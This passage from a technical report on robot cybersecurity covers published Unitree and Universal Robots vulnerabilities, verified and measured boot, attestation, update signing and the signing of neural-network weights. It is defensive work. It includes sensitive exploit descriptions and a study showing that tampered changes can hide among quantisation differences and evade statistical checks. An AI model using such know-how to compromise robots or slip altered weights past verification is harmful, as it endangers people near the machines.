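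Storage space is not a serious obstacle to checking settings for tampering, even on a small safety controller. *Small Wonder* (Black Hat, 2021), a set of conference slides, includes a teardown of the UR3 that identifies the robot's safety chip as an NXP LPC4437 microcontroller. Chips of this class typically have hundreds of kilobytes of permanent memory. A common type of authentication code needs a 32-byte key, and Ed25519, a compact modern signature scheme, uses a 32-byte public key and a 64-byte signature. The controller can check the settings once at start-up, so the check need not slow its supervision of the moving arm.

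Most of the cost comes from managing the keys. A secret key must be stored in memory that someone holding the circuit board cannot read, which may mean adding a security chip. The factory has to load a different key into every controller, and when a technician replaces a board, someone has to issue a new key. A public key can be the same on every robot and need not be secret, but it must be stored in memory that an intruder cannot overwrite. The manufacturer must also guard the matching private key for as long as the robots are in use. With either kind of key, the new checking code runs on the safety controller and needs the same safety assessment as the rest of its software. That assessment may well cost more than the security chip.

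### Is a separate safety controller enough?

A separate computer that stops the robot whenever a person is in danger might seem to make security elsewhere in the robot unnecessary. ABB used part of this argument in 2017 when it responded to the attack on its pendant's display. MiR did the same in its advisory on the Wi-Fi password, where it wrote that the flaw does not affect the safety PLC's emergency stop.

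The argument has some merit. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-004* describes two software interfaces that let an intruder take control of the company's robots without a password. A robot under an intruder's control should still stop in front of a person if its safety PLC has its original program. But MiR's statement about the emergency stop applies only to the Wi-Fi flaw by itself. The company's advisory on the PLC password warns that this flaw and the Wi-Fi flaw are especially critical in combination.

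| Case | Where the intruder starts | Route to the safety controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 with default passwords | Robot's Wi-Fi hotspot | Internal network and default PLC password | Robot no longer stops for people |
| MiR100 with a new PLC password only | Robot's Wi-Fi hotspot | Blocked by the password | Robot can be steered but should still stop |
| Universal Robots arms, 2017 | Main computer | Settings file loaded at restart | Safety limits changed |
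| TRITON | Plant's office network | Engineering workstation, with the key in the programming position | Controllers reprogrammed, then a safe shutdown |

A separate safety controller protects people only if an intruder in another part of the system cannot change its program or settings. On the Universal Robots arms, a separate chip ran the safety logic, but the main computer stored the settings file.

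A safety controller protects only against the hazards it was designed to handle, even if nobody can access it. It would not stop an intruder from parking a mobile robot across an emergency exit or copying the factory's floor maps. A robot whose scanners detect obstacles at ankle height may also miss the edge of a loading dock.

Main computers still have serious flaws. In May 2026, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed one that let anyone who could reach a particular network service run commands on the arm's main computer without a password. Version 5.25.1 of the software fixes it, and owners who cannot update can switch the service off. The advisory does not discuss the effect on safety functions, so an owner who finds that an intruder has used the flaw should validate the safety settings again, even if the checksum on the screen still matches the one on the label.

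## Firmware on Unitree robots, and how verified start-up and signed updates work

Most of the safeguards described so far are programs, and an intruder who can install their own firmware can remove them. The robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree are a well-documented example. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers study these robots because they are available and affordable. The list of known flaws in Unitree robots is long partly because many people have looked for them, and more expensive robots may have just as many unpublished flaws.

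### How researchers took control

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the way Unitree robots join a Wi-Fi network. The owner's phone sends the network's name and password to the robot over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted this exchange with the same keys on every unit, and accepted any phone that could encrypt one fixed word with those keys. They then passed the network name and password to a system script without filtering them, so a command inserted in that text ran with full privileges. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1 humanoid.

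Five months later, Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher published two flaws in the Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that programs on the robot exchange messages over DDS, a messaging system common in robotics. One kind of message contains a small program for the robot to store and link to a button on its hand controller. The robot accepted such messages from anyone on its network. When somebody next pressed the button, the program ran with full privileges. The link to the button survives a restart, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026). The other flaw reached the same code through the phone app, which kept the owner's programs in a database on the phone. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27510*, nothing protected the integrity of those programs.

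In August 2026, Laflamme published two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU humanoid. An attacker on the robot's network can exploit one of them by combining several weaknesses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists these as a bridge to the robot's internal messages that requires no credentials, a key that every program on the robot can read, and an upload function that lets the sender save a file anywhere on the disk.

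The other attack starts from Bluetooth range, and its weakest point was in Unitree's cloud. Any nearby device could obtain an encrypted copy of the robot's key, which only the cloud service could decrypt. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the service decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, whether or not they owned the robot. The key unlocked the Wi-Fi setup code, where an overlong input overwrote neighbouring memory and gave Laflamme full control. He writes that an intruder could then replace the AI models or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg.

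| Flaw | Missing check | Affected firmware | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi setup, several models (September 2025) | Whether the phone belongs to the owner; whether the text contains a command | Firmware current on 20 September 2025 | Unitree announced most fixes on 29 September; no version confirmed |
| Go2, network messages (February 2026) | Who sent the program | V1.1.7 to V1.1.9; V1.1.11 on the EDU version | Laflamme's attack failed on the ordinary V1.1.11; the EDU version will probably stay open |
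| Go2, phone app (February 2026) | Whether someone had altered the stored program | V1.1.7 to V1.1.11 | V1.1.13, according to Unitree |
| G1 EDU, network (August 2026) | Who sent the messages; where the uploaded file goes | Through 1.5.2 | No fixed version confirmed |
| G1 EDU, Bluetooth (August 2026) | Whether the account owns the robot; how long the input is | Through 1.5.2 | Cloud check fixed by 6 August; no fixed firmware confirmed |

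The new ownership check in the cloud blocks the route Laflamme demonstrated. But the memory error is on the robot, and someone who already has the robot's key may still be able to exploit the error. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials, although the version Laflamme demonstrated needed a Unitree account. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that, at the end of August, no accessible guidance from Unitree named a version that fixes either flaw.

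Both the 2025 and the 2026 Bluetooth attacks could in principle spread from robot to robot. Laflamme tested this with two G1s in one room, so spread through a warehouse is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### Updates without signatures

In February 2026, Unitree's robots did not check who had made a firmware update, according to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) that credits Makris with the discovery. Each update package contains an encrypted payload and an MD5 digest. The robot calculates the decryption key from a number in the package and constants built into its update program, which are the same on every robot of a given generation. Anyone who has read these constants can unpack an update, change it, and repack it with a new digest. The robot cannot distinguish the result from a genuine update. Chan and colleagues had found nearly the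 same mistake in the update files for Universal Robots' UR3.

The flaw appears to affect everything Unitree sold at the time, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), though that record lists only Go1 and Go2 models. For the older Go1, NVD's *CVE-2025-45467* describes an update check that relied on MD5 alone. No fix for the newer package format is confirmed. AHA! chose not to notify Unitree before publishing, citing past hostility, so the company had no time to prepare a fix. That decision looks harsh because Laflamme, who had been dealing with Unitree's security team for four months, found it prompt and professional.

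An attacker still has to get the forged package onto a robot, and AHA! knew of no public method for doing so without the owner's knowledge. But owners install files themselves, so an attacker could post the package on a forum and advertise it as an upgrade that unlocks new movements.

### What is known about start-up

The Go2 appears to lack the start-up check. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) connected a computer to the USB port of the main board, which uses a Rockchip processor. In the chip's service mode, they could copy the robot's entire storage without a password. They report that this mode also permits writing and that the board does not enforce secure boot. They publish evidence only of the copying, and infer that an altered system would start and persist. The inference is reasonable, but they would have needed to start the robot from an altered image to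 settle it.

It is unknown whether the G1 checks signatures at start-up. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took one apart and found a Rockchip RK3588 processor and accessible debug connections. He based his list of start-up weaknesses on public information about the chip, which does not show how Unitree configured it. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao offer a better clue in an abstract in CCC's *Schedule*, the programme of a German hacker congress. They report that they altered program files on the consumer model, the G1 AIR, to unlock movements that Unitree had blocked. Since the robot ran the altered programs, either it did not check those files or the researchers had first disabled the check.

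Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's security probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. His comparison table lists it as having no hard-coded secrets, but his own findings contradict this. Unitree encrypts the G1's configuration files in two layers, and the outer layer uses one fixed key for every G1, which he recovered in under 0.02 seconds. He could not break the inner layer, which depends on the individual robot's hardware.

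The Go2 has no effective protection against rollback either. Laflamme and his colleague began by installing firmware V1.1.7 with a recovery script from an online community of Unitree owners. They chose that version because the 2025 Bluetooth flaw still gave them access to it.

### What the FCC decided about updates

Because some fixes are unconfirmed, it is important that owners can still receive updates. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US regulator for radio equipment, added "advanced robotic devices" made in any foreign country to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. New models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States unless the Department of War grants an exemption. Owners may keep the robots they have, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC has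 already authorised.

Without a waiver, the listing would also have blocked firmware updates, because the FCC treats an update as a change to an authorised device and its rules no longer allow such changes to listed equipment. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspends this ban until at least 1 January 2029 for updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep the robot working. Unitree may therefore lawfully send a fix to a G1 authorised before the listing, but the waiver does not require it to write fixes or sign them.

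A robot bought in 2028 may well be in use long after the waiver expires. The FCC has extended a similar waiver for drones by two years, so it will probably extend this one too, but buyers cannot count on that.

### Verified start-up on an NVIDIA Jetson

Verified start-up needs one piece of code that nobody can change and a key that nobody can replace. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers that robots use to run neural networks, and the Go2 can carry one, the Jetson Orin NX, beside its Rockchip board. On these modules, the unchangeable code is the boot ROM, a program built permanently into the chip. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how the chip keeps the key in fuses, tiny elements that each store one bit, which the factory can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a stored value of 1 can later become 3 or 5, but not 4.

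The manufacturer burns a digest of its public key into the fuses. Storing the digest instead of the key saves space, since a SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes and a common size of RSA public key takes 384. The public key is kept in ordinary storage beside the bootloader, the program that loads the rest of the system. At power-on, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, written for its automotive chips, the boot ROM computes the key's digest and compares it with the one in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader. If they don't, start-up halts, according to a guide from RidgeRun, which writes software for Jetson boards. An intruder who substitutes a different public key therefore fails the digest check, and the genuine public key can't be used to sign an altered bootloader.

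According to NVIDIA, the fuse-based check ends at the bootloader, so everything after that must be checked separately. On current Jetsons, the next stage is UEFI, the start-up software also found in PCs. UEFI uses a separate set of keys to check the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel must then check the file system, which holds the robot's own programs.

A manufacturer who burns the fuses and goes no further has a robot with a verified bootloader that will load any kernel. This mistake is easy to make. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Secure boot step-by-step on Jetson Orin Nano (P3767-0005)*, the developer wa1tf0r had worked through the keys and the signing commands and still could not tell whether those steps were enough.

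The file system is too large to hash in full at every start-up, so Linux can use a tree of digests instead. Suppose the file system takes up 8 GiB, or about 2.1 million blocks of 4 KiB each. The manufacturer computes the digest of every block and packs the digests, 128 at a time, into new blocks. It repeats this with the new blocks until one block is left, which takes three layers, and signs only the digest of that last block. Whenever the robot reads a block, the kernel hashes it and the blocks above it in the tree, up to the signed digest. This takes four hash calculations instead of two million.

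This works only for files that never change between updates. Maps, logs, calibration values and the owner's programs have to go in a writable area outside the tree, so each needs its own protection, such as the authentication codes for ABB's calibration values. The program planted in the February 2026 attack on the Go2 would have survived verified start-up because it was stored where the robot keeps the programs that owners write, which no manufacturer can sign in advance.

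Small controllers can use a simpler form of verified start-up. *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (2026) describes an electric scooter whose microcontroller runs unchangeable code after every reset and checks the application before starting it. This check uses a secret key instead of a public one, so each scooter needs its own secret key.

A failed check also has to leave the robot in a safe state, with the motors unpowered and the brakes on. However, an arm that won't start halts production, and a faulty storage chip can make the check fail as easily as an intruder can. The robot therefore needs a recovery mode that accepts a new signed image.

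### Measured start-up and attestation

Verified start-up blocks altered software. Measured start-up lets the software run but keeps a record of it that later software cannot erase. Each piece of software computes the digest of the next one before starting it, and sends the digest to a register in a security chip, usually a TPM (trusted platform module). No program can write a value of its choice into the register. It can only trigger this calculation:

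new value = hash(old value, digest of next component)

A toy hash shows how the record builds up. It multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new digest and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, a bootloader with digest 12 sets the register to 12, a kernel with digest 45 sets it to 29, and a file system with digest 30 sets it to 33. If an intruder alters the kernel so that its digest becomes 46, the kernel sets the register to 30 instead of 29, and the file system then sets it to 40 instead of 33.

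With the toy hash, the intruder could restore the register to 33 by submitting a made-up component with digest 53. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a digest. The intruder could reset the register by restarting the robot, but then the genuine bootloader would measure the altered kernel again before running it.

Measurements are reliable only if the code that takes the first one is genuine. An intruder who can replace that code can make it submit the genuine bootloader's digest while starting a different bootloader. Manufacturers therefore combine measurement with verified start-up by having the boot ROM verify the code that takes the first measurement.

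In remote attestation, a server uses the register to decide whether to trust a robot. The server sends the robot a random number. The robot's security chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature, confirms that the reply contains the number it sent, and looks up the register's value in a list of approved ones. Because the number is new each time, a compromised robot cannot replay an earlier answer. A warehouse's fleet server could refuse to give jobs to any robot that fails these checks.

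The server needs a record of which chip belongs to which robot. Otherwise, a compromised robot could forward the server's question to a healthy one and return its answer. The Go2 had no such safeguard in 2025. Huang and colleagues found that when an owner registered the robot, it gave Unitree's cloud no proof of a secret or hardware identity of its own, so a stranger who knew the serial number and the shared key could claim the robot first.

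The main work is keeping the list of approved values up to date. A fleet with three approved bootloaders, four kernels and five file systems has 60 valid combinations, each with its own register value. Servers usually also request the log of individual digests, repeat the calculation to confirm that the log matches the register, and then check each component separately, so the list needs 12 values instead of 60.

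### Signing updates

A signature on the update package would have closed the gap that Makris found, and AHA! suggests this. But the start-up check and the update check have to follow the same rules. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), on the protected processors that hold keys in cars, warns that checking at start-up cannot prevent a compromise if the update process accepts malicious code as valid. Conversely, if only the update program checks signatures, someone with access to a port like the Go2's can bypass the check by writing straight to storage.

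To prevent rollback, the manufacturer gives each release a security number, and the robot stores the lowest number it will accept. Suppose releases 9 to 11 have the number 4 and contain a known flaw. Release 12 fixes the flaw and has the number 5. Once release 12 has started properly, the robot raises its minimum to 5, and the bootloader then rejects releases 9 to 11 despite their valid signatures. Releases that fix no security flaw keep the old number, so a factory can still return to an earlier one if an update disrupts production.

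The minimum version number must be stored where an intruder cannot lower it. Fuses are the obvious place, but each increase uses one up. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose allows 32 increases, or one every seven and a half months over 20 years. A manufacturer that raised the minimum with every monthly release would run out in under three years.

Updates also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a flat battery halfway through. A robot with two storage slots runs from one while it writes the new version to the other, then restarts from the new one. If the new version fails to start several times, the bootloader returns to the old slot. The scooter's designers mention using either one slot, to fit the largest possible firmware, or two, to install updates safely. If the robot raises its minimum security number before the new version has been shown to work, and that version then fails, the bootloader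 will reject the old version too and the robot will be unable to start.

### Who holds the signing keys

If one key signs every update, anyone who steals it can control every robot. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software safely, divides the work among several keys. The root key, kept offline, signs the list of other valid keys, and its holders can replace those keys by signing a new list. The targets key signs the list of approved files and their digests. The snapshot key signs a statement of which lists belong together, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one. The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of what is newest, perhaps every day, so it has to be on an internet-connected server. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide a new update from robots for a while but cannot approve a false one. TUF can require signatures from several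 people for the root key, for example any three of five.

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which, like robots, have one powerful computer and many weak ones. One repository holds every approved firmware image, signed offline. A second, called the director, is online and lists the images each vehicle should install. The main computer installs an image only if both repositories list it. Small controllers that cannot run all these checks may verify only the director's signature. On a robot, those would be the motor controllers, so an intruder who had the director's key and controlled the main computer could load false firmware into them. The motor controllers should do the full check if they have enough memory.

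Short-lived statements cause trouble in plants with no internet connection, where a robot may also lack a reliable clock. Someone can bring the update and a recent timestamp on a USB stick. An expired statement should stop the robot from installing anything new, but not from working.

Manufacturers also need test keys, because developers sign trial versions many times a day on ordinary computers. If the factory burns the digest of a test key into robots for sale, everyone who has ever held that key can make valid firmware for them, and nobody can undo the fuses. The factory can catch the mistake by trying to start an image signed with the test key on a few finished robots, which should refuse it. A leaked production key is just as serious. Some chips have room for several key digests and a fuse to retire each one, and a manufacturer choosing a chip for a machine with a long life should want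 that feature. (The same care applies to the keys that sign a neural network's weights.)

### Updating only when the robot cannot hurt anyone

Unlike a phone, a robot can't always restart safely. A robot arm may be holding an engine block above somebody's workbench, for example. Before installing an update, a robot should put down its load, stop and apply its brakes. A mobile robot should be parked on level ground, preferably on its charger. A humanoid that balances on two legs needs support, because it falls over when its motor control stops. Mayoral-Vilches photographed the G1 hanging in a support harness, which its users need for testing and maintenance and should also use during updates.

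The main computer alone should not determine whether conditions are safe, since an intruder may control it. The safety controller can measure whether the joints are still and the brakes are on, and allow the restart only if both are true. A person at the robot can confirm the update by pressing a button, though this becomes tedious in a fleet of several hundred.

The main computer and the motor controllers also have to change versions together. If the new main program sends speeds in different units from those the old motor firmware expects, the robot can move dangerously even though both versions are genuine. The robot should therefore keep the motors off until every controller has reported the version that belongs to the release. If the update changes a safety function, somebody has to test that function again before people go near the robot.

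### What start-up checks miss

All the Bluetooth and network attacks on Unitree's robots took control of a robot that was already running. Verified start-up would not have stopped them, because the flaw was in the genuine firmware. It would have forced the intruder to break in again after a restart, at least if they had changed only verified files. If many other infected robots were in the same room, they might reinfect the restarted robot within a few seconds.

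Attestation has the same weakness. A robot running genuine but flawed firmware reports the same approved value before and after a break-in. Linux can also measure each program when it loads, which would reveal a new file, but code injected into a running program's memory doesn't change the register. So a manufacturer still has to fix flaws quickly, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make a legal duty, and keep a break-in on the main computer from reaching the safety controller.

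Debug ports let technicians revive a dead board, but an attacker can also use them to bypass all the protections described above. Huang and colleagues recommend that Unitree lock the Go2's USB service mode so that it accepts only signed firmware and rejects old versions. A manufacturer can close other debug connections with a fuse, or open them only for a technician who presents a signed permit for that robot. Attackers can get physical access much more easily to a robot dog that patrols a public building, or one that has had several previous owners, than to a robot arm in a locked factory.

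Motor drives and other small boards are often less well protected than the main computer. *Advancing Control Electronics for Next-Generation Astronomical Fiber Robotic Positioners* (2026) describes about 1,500 tiny robots that aim optical fibres in a telescope. Their boards receive new firmware over a shared cable and check it with a 32-bit checksum. If the image is damaged, the board waits for a new one instead of starting it. This protects against accidental damage, which is probably enough inside a sealed instrument. With the same design on a factory robot, anyone who could send messages on the cable could reprogram the motors. ABB's axis computer similarly loaded unsigned firmware in 2017.

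The main computer can check the signature on the drive's firmware before passing it on. This is the simpler remedy, but it fails if someone takes over the main computer. It is better to store the public key in the drive and have the drive check the signature itself. If a drive has no room for that, a physical switch like the one on the Triconex controllers would still give some protection.

### Owners who want to change the software

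Locking the firmware also stops owners from changing it. After the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, and told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." If every stage of start-up had been verified, owners could not have modified the robots this way and would have had to wait for Unitree to fix them. Locked firmware also hinders researchers. Laflamme could examine the Go2 partly because its owners' community had worked out how to install firmware of their choice.

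The problem gets worse as a robot ages. If the manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting that robot model, a locked robot will keep running its last signed firmware, including its flaws, until it is scrapped.

One answer is to let owners add their own key. The owner turns a switch inside the casing, the robot erases the manufacturer's secrets, and from then on it starts software signed by the owner and shows this clearly on its screen. Attestation would also report the change, so that a warehouse could decide whether to admit the robot. Turning the switch requires physical access, so a thief who already has the robot could do it, but an intruder on the network could not.

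The safety controller should not be part of this arrangement. A hobbyist who rewrites a robot dog's walking software mostly risks damaging the robot, but changing its stopping distance endangers people who never agreed to the change. If the safety controller accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, owners can still repair and improve nearly everything else. This requires a separate safety controller, and on the G1, according to Laflamme, anyone who controls the main software can switch off collision detection.

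### Signatures that have to last twenty years

An industrial robot may work for 20 years, and its boot ROM will check signatures the same way throughout. Few cryptographic methods stay secure that long. MD5, the hash used in Unitree's update packages, dates from 1992, and by 2004 researchers could produce two different files with the same digest.

NVIDIA lists RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures for its automotive chips. All three rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve, which would let a forger calculate the private key from the public one. Ed25519, which fits easily on a small safety controller, is a form of EdDSA and has the same weakness. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but a robot sold in 2027 has to resist forgery until 2047. Later updates cannot change the boot ROM. Even if they add stronger checks to the kernel and everything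 above it, a forger who broke the ROM's signature scheme could supply a false bootloader that skips those checks.

Newer schemes avoid the problem but have longer signatures. An ML-DSA signature, one of the replacements that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024, takes up 3,309 bytes at the scheme's middle strength, compared with 64 for Ed25519. SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, but their security depends only on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken far less than they weaken Ed25519. A bootloader is typically hundreds of kilobytes or more, so either signature adds little to its size.

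Some older hash-based schemes have shorter signatures, but the signer may use each part of the private key only once. If the signer uses the same part twice, a forger may be able to produce a third signature. This restriction is reasonable for a manufacturer that signs a bootloader a few times a year on one well-guarded machine, but restoring that machine from a backup is dangerous if it then starts reusing old parts of the key.

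A manufacturer that doubts the security of the newer signature scheme can sign each bootloader with both the old scheme and the new one, and have the boot ROM require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. This has to be decided before the chip goes into production, which for many robot makers is before they buy it.

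## Signing a model's weights with the OpenSSF scheme

Verified boot protects a robot's programs but often leaves out its neural networks. Manufacturers may keep the weights in ordinary storage, outside the verified file system, so that they can replace a network without updating the whole system. An intruder who gains control of such a robot even once can replace the network that detects people, and the robot will load the false network at every restart.

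A signature on the model lets the robot detect the swap. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation developed the format with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

### From a folder of files to one signature

For example, a warehouse robot's person detector might be a folder of five files: the weights, the list of classes the network can recognise, the detection thresholds, the settings for preparing camera images, and a note of which robots may use the model. The signing tool computes a digest of each file, by default with SHA-256, and lists the file paths and digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and writes it, with the signature, to a sixth file, leaving the original five unchanged.

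CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection of files. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because somebody could combine genuine weights from March with genuine thresholds from June, and every signature would be valid although nobody had tested that combination.

To verify the model, the robot checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of the files on its disk and compares them with the signed ones. A single changed bit in any listed file makes the check fail.

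Whether an added file makes verification fail depends on the configuration. Sigstore's *Releases*, the release notes from the open-source project that maintains the tool, list an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. A robot should not use this option, because its software might load an added file, such as a second set of thresholds. The signer can also exclude files, and newer versions of the tool record these exclusions in the signature so the verifier can skip the same files. A developer who carelessly excludes the thresholds could therefore leave them unchecked on every robot.

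### A key, a certificate or a ten-minute identity

The simplest method is to sign with a key pair and store the public key on the robot. With certificates, the robot stores only the manufacturer's root certificate, so the manufacturer can change its signing key without updating the robots.

Sigstore's own signing service leaves no long-lived key to steal. The signer logs in with an account, for example from Google or GitHub, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the model and then discards the key. A public log records each signing, so a company that watches the log can notice when somebody else signs a model in its name. The verifier has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular company email address.

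This method relies on expired certificates being useless to an attacker, but until recently they could be used to sign new files. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. Because of the way Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker with one stolen login token could use that key to sign new files indefinitely. The maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day they received the report. The model-signing tool uses Sigstore's Python library, which was among those affected, so anyone who verifies models this way should update it.

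### Versions and users

Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* on 10 October 2025, and it was still the latest version in May 2026. The project has called its interface stable since version 1.0, but the package listing still classes the tool as alpha software.

In version 1.0, a serious bug could make the command-line tool report that verification had passed, and return the code for success, when verification had failed. A robot whose start-up script relied on that code would have loaded altered weights. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but after each tool update, a robot maker should still change one byte of a signed model and confirm that the robot refuses to load it.

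NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, and PyPI (2026), the Python package index, lists a preview version of the tool from Red Hat. Checking has spread more slowly than signing, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, notes that recipients still have to enforce signature checks manually. These adopters publish models or supply server software, so a robot maker would probably have to build its own signature checking.

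### Checking without the internet

Verification with a key needs only the model, the signature file and the public key, so it works in a plant with no internet connection. A robot can also verify signatures from Sigstore's service offline, because the signature file includes proof that the signing was recorded in the log. But the robot also needs Sigstore's root keys, and somebody has to bring it new ones when they change. A plain key or the manufacturer's own certificate is easier to maintain.

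NVIDIA instructs users to download its certificate just before verifying a model. A robot should leave the factory with the certificate or public key, and the verification program, already in its verified file system, so that an intruder cannot replace them.

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. On a robot, the second check is more important because the files may stay on the disk for months.

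The tool can sign with a key held in a hardware token, using one of three standard elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break these signatures, as it could break firmware signatures. The problem is less serious for models because an update can replace the program that checks their signatures, but not the boot ROM that checks firmware.

### The right model for the right robot

Suppose a manufacturer sells two carts, the W1 with a camera at knee height and the W2 with one at head height. Each has a validly signed person detector. If a technician copies the W1's detector onto a W2, the signature check passes, but the network receives images from an angle it wasn't trained on.

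OMS reserves a section for custom fields, which could hold the robot type, but in June 2025 its developers listed support for these fields as still to come. A small file in the signed folder can hold the same information. For the W2, it could contain `robot=W2, firmware=4.2-4.5, release=17`. The robot compares these values with its own type and firmware version, which it reads from its verified firmware rather than a settings file that an intruder could edit. The release number prevents rollback if the robot also stores the lowest number it will accept. If the file is missing, the robot should refuse the model.

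The firmware range matters because the firmware often prepares the images for the network. If version 4.6 swaps the red and blue channels in those images, an older network may miss people even though both the firmware and the weights are genuine.

Server operators can use similar rules. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a test in which a model entered an isolated network as part of one signed file. The server cluster refused the model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid.

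*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a manifest that lets only approved hardware use confidential weights. The manifest mainly protects the model's owner against copying, and the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### When the check fails

A robot should never load a model that has failed the check, even if it displays a warning. The right fallback depends on what the network does. If it only chooses how to grip a parcel, the robot can stop picking and wait for a technician. If it helps to set the speed near people, the robot has to operate as if someone could be anywhere. It could then drive at walking pace or slower using only its laser scanners, provided that the manufacturer has assessed this mode too.

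Another option is to keep the previous model in a second storage slot and verify it in the same way. But an intruder could damage the new model to make the robot return to an old one with a known flaw. Once the new model has proved reliable, the manufacturer can prevent this by raising the minimum release number, though the robot then has no older model to fall back on. An intruder who can write to the disk can therefore always stop the robot from working normally, but this is much better than letting it run with a person detector that has been tampered with.

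### Why the deployed file needs its own signature

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, so that an insider cannot alter it unnoticed between training and publication. A training team may sign dozens of experimental models that nobody intends to use near people, so the robot should accept only models signed with a separate release key. The manufacturer uses this key once a model has passed its tests.

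The file on the robot also differs from the one that came out of training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the robot's chip. Either step changes the bytes, so the digest in the first signature no longer matches.

Two conversions of the same weights can differ even if nobody has tampered with either. In a simple form of quantisation, the converter divides each weight by a scale and stores the nearest whole number. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 7, which the robot reads back as 0.35. With a scale of 0.049, the same weight is stored as 8 and read back as 0.392. This example exaggerates the difference between the scales, but smaller differences occur because some processors round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice.

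Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have enough information to repeat a conversion. They examined 198 of the most popular collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded all the necessary details. They tried to rebuild two files from each of four collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the network, seven matched on an ordinary PC processor.

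The converter uses calibration data to determine which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration file from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A manufacturer should therefore keep the calibration file as well as the images or text used to compute it.

The study covers language models converted on ordinary processors. The output of compilers for robot chips can be even harder to reproduce. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, times several ways of doing each calculation on the chip and keeps the fastest, so two runs can produce different files.

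### Linking the deployed file to the tested one

If the conversion is hard to repeat exactly, a checker could convert the model again and accept small differences. Liu and Tsai found that this leaves too much room for tampering. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide up to two million small, scattered changes among the differences that legitimate conversions produce. With a few carefully chosen changes, they also made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the changes.

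Checking a random sample can also miss small changes. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million groups of 256. If an attacker alters 100 groups and the checker rebuilds a random 1% of all groups, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of catching at least one altered group. If the attacker alters only one group, the chance is 1%.

The manufacturer should therefore sign the deployed file itself, together with a record of where it came from:

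| Entry in the signed record | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the trained weights | Which training result the manufacturer converted |
| Digest of the calibration file | Which data guided the conversion |
| Converter and compiler versions, settings and chip | How to repeat the conversion |
| Digest of the deployed file | Which file the robot should run |
| Digest of the test report | Which tests the deployed file passed |

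The last entry requires the manufacturer to test the converted model on the robot's chip. Conversion can lower the network's confidence that it has detected a person from 0.51 to 0.49, causing it to miss that person if the threshold is 0.5. Tests on the trained model alone would also not reveal hidden behaviour that appears only after quantisation.

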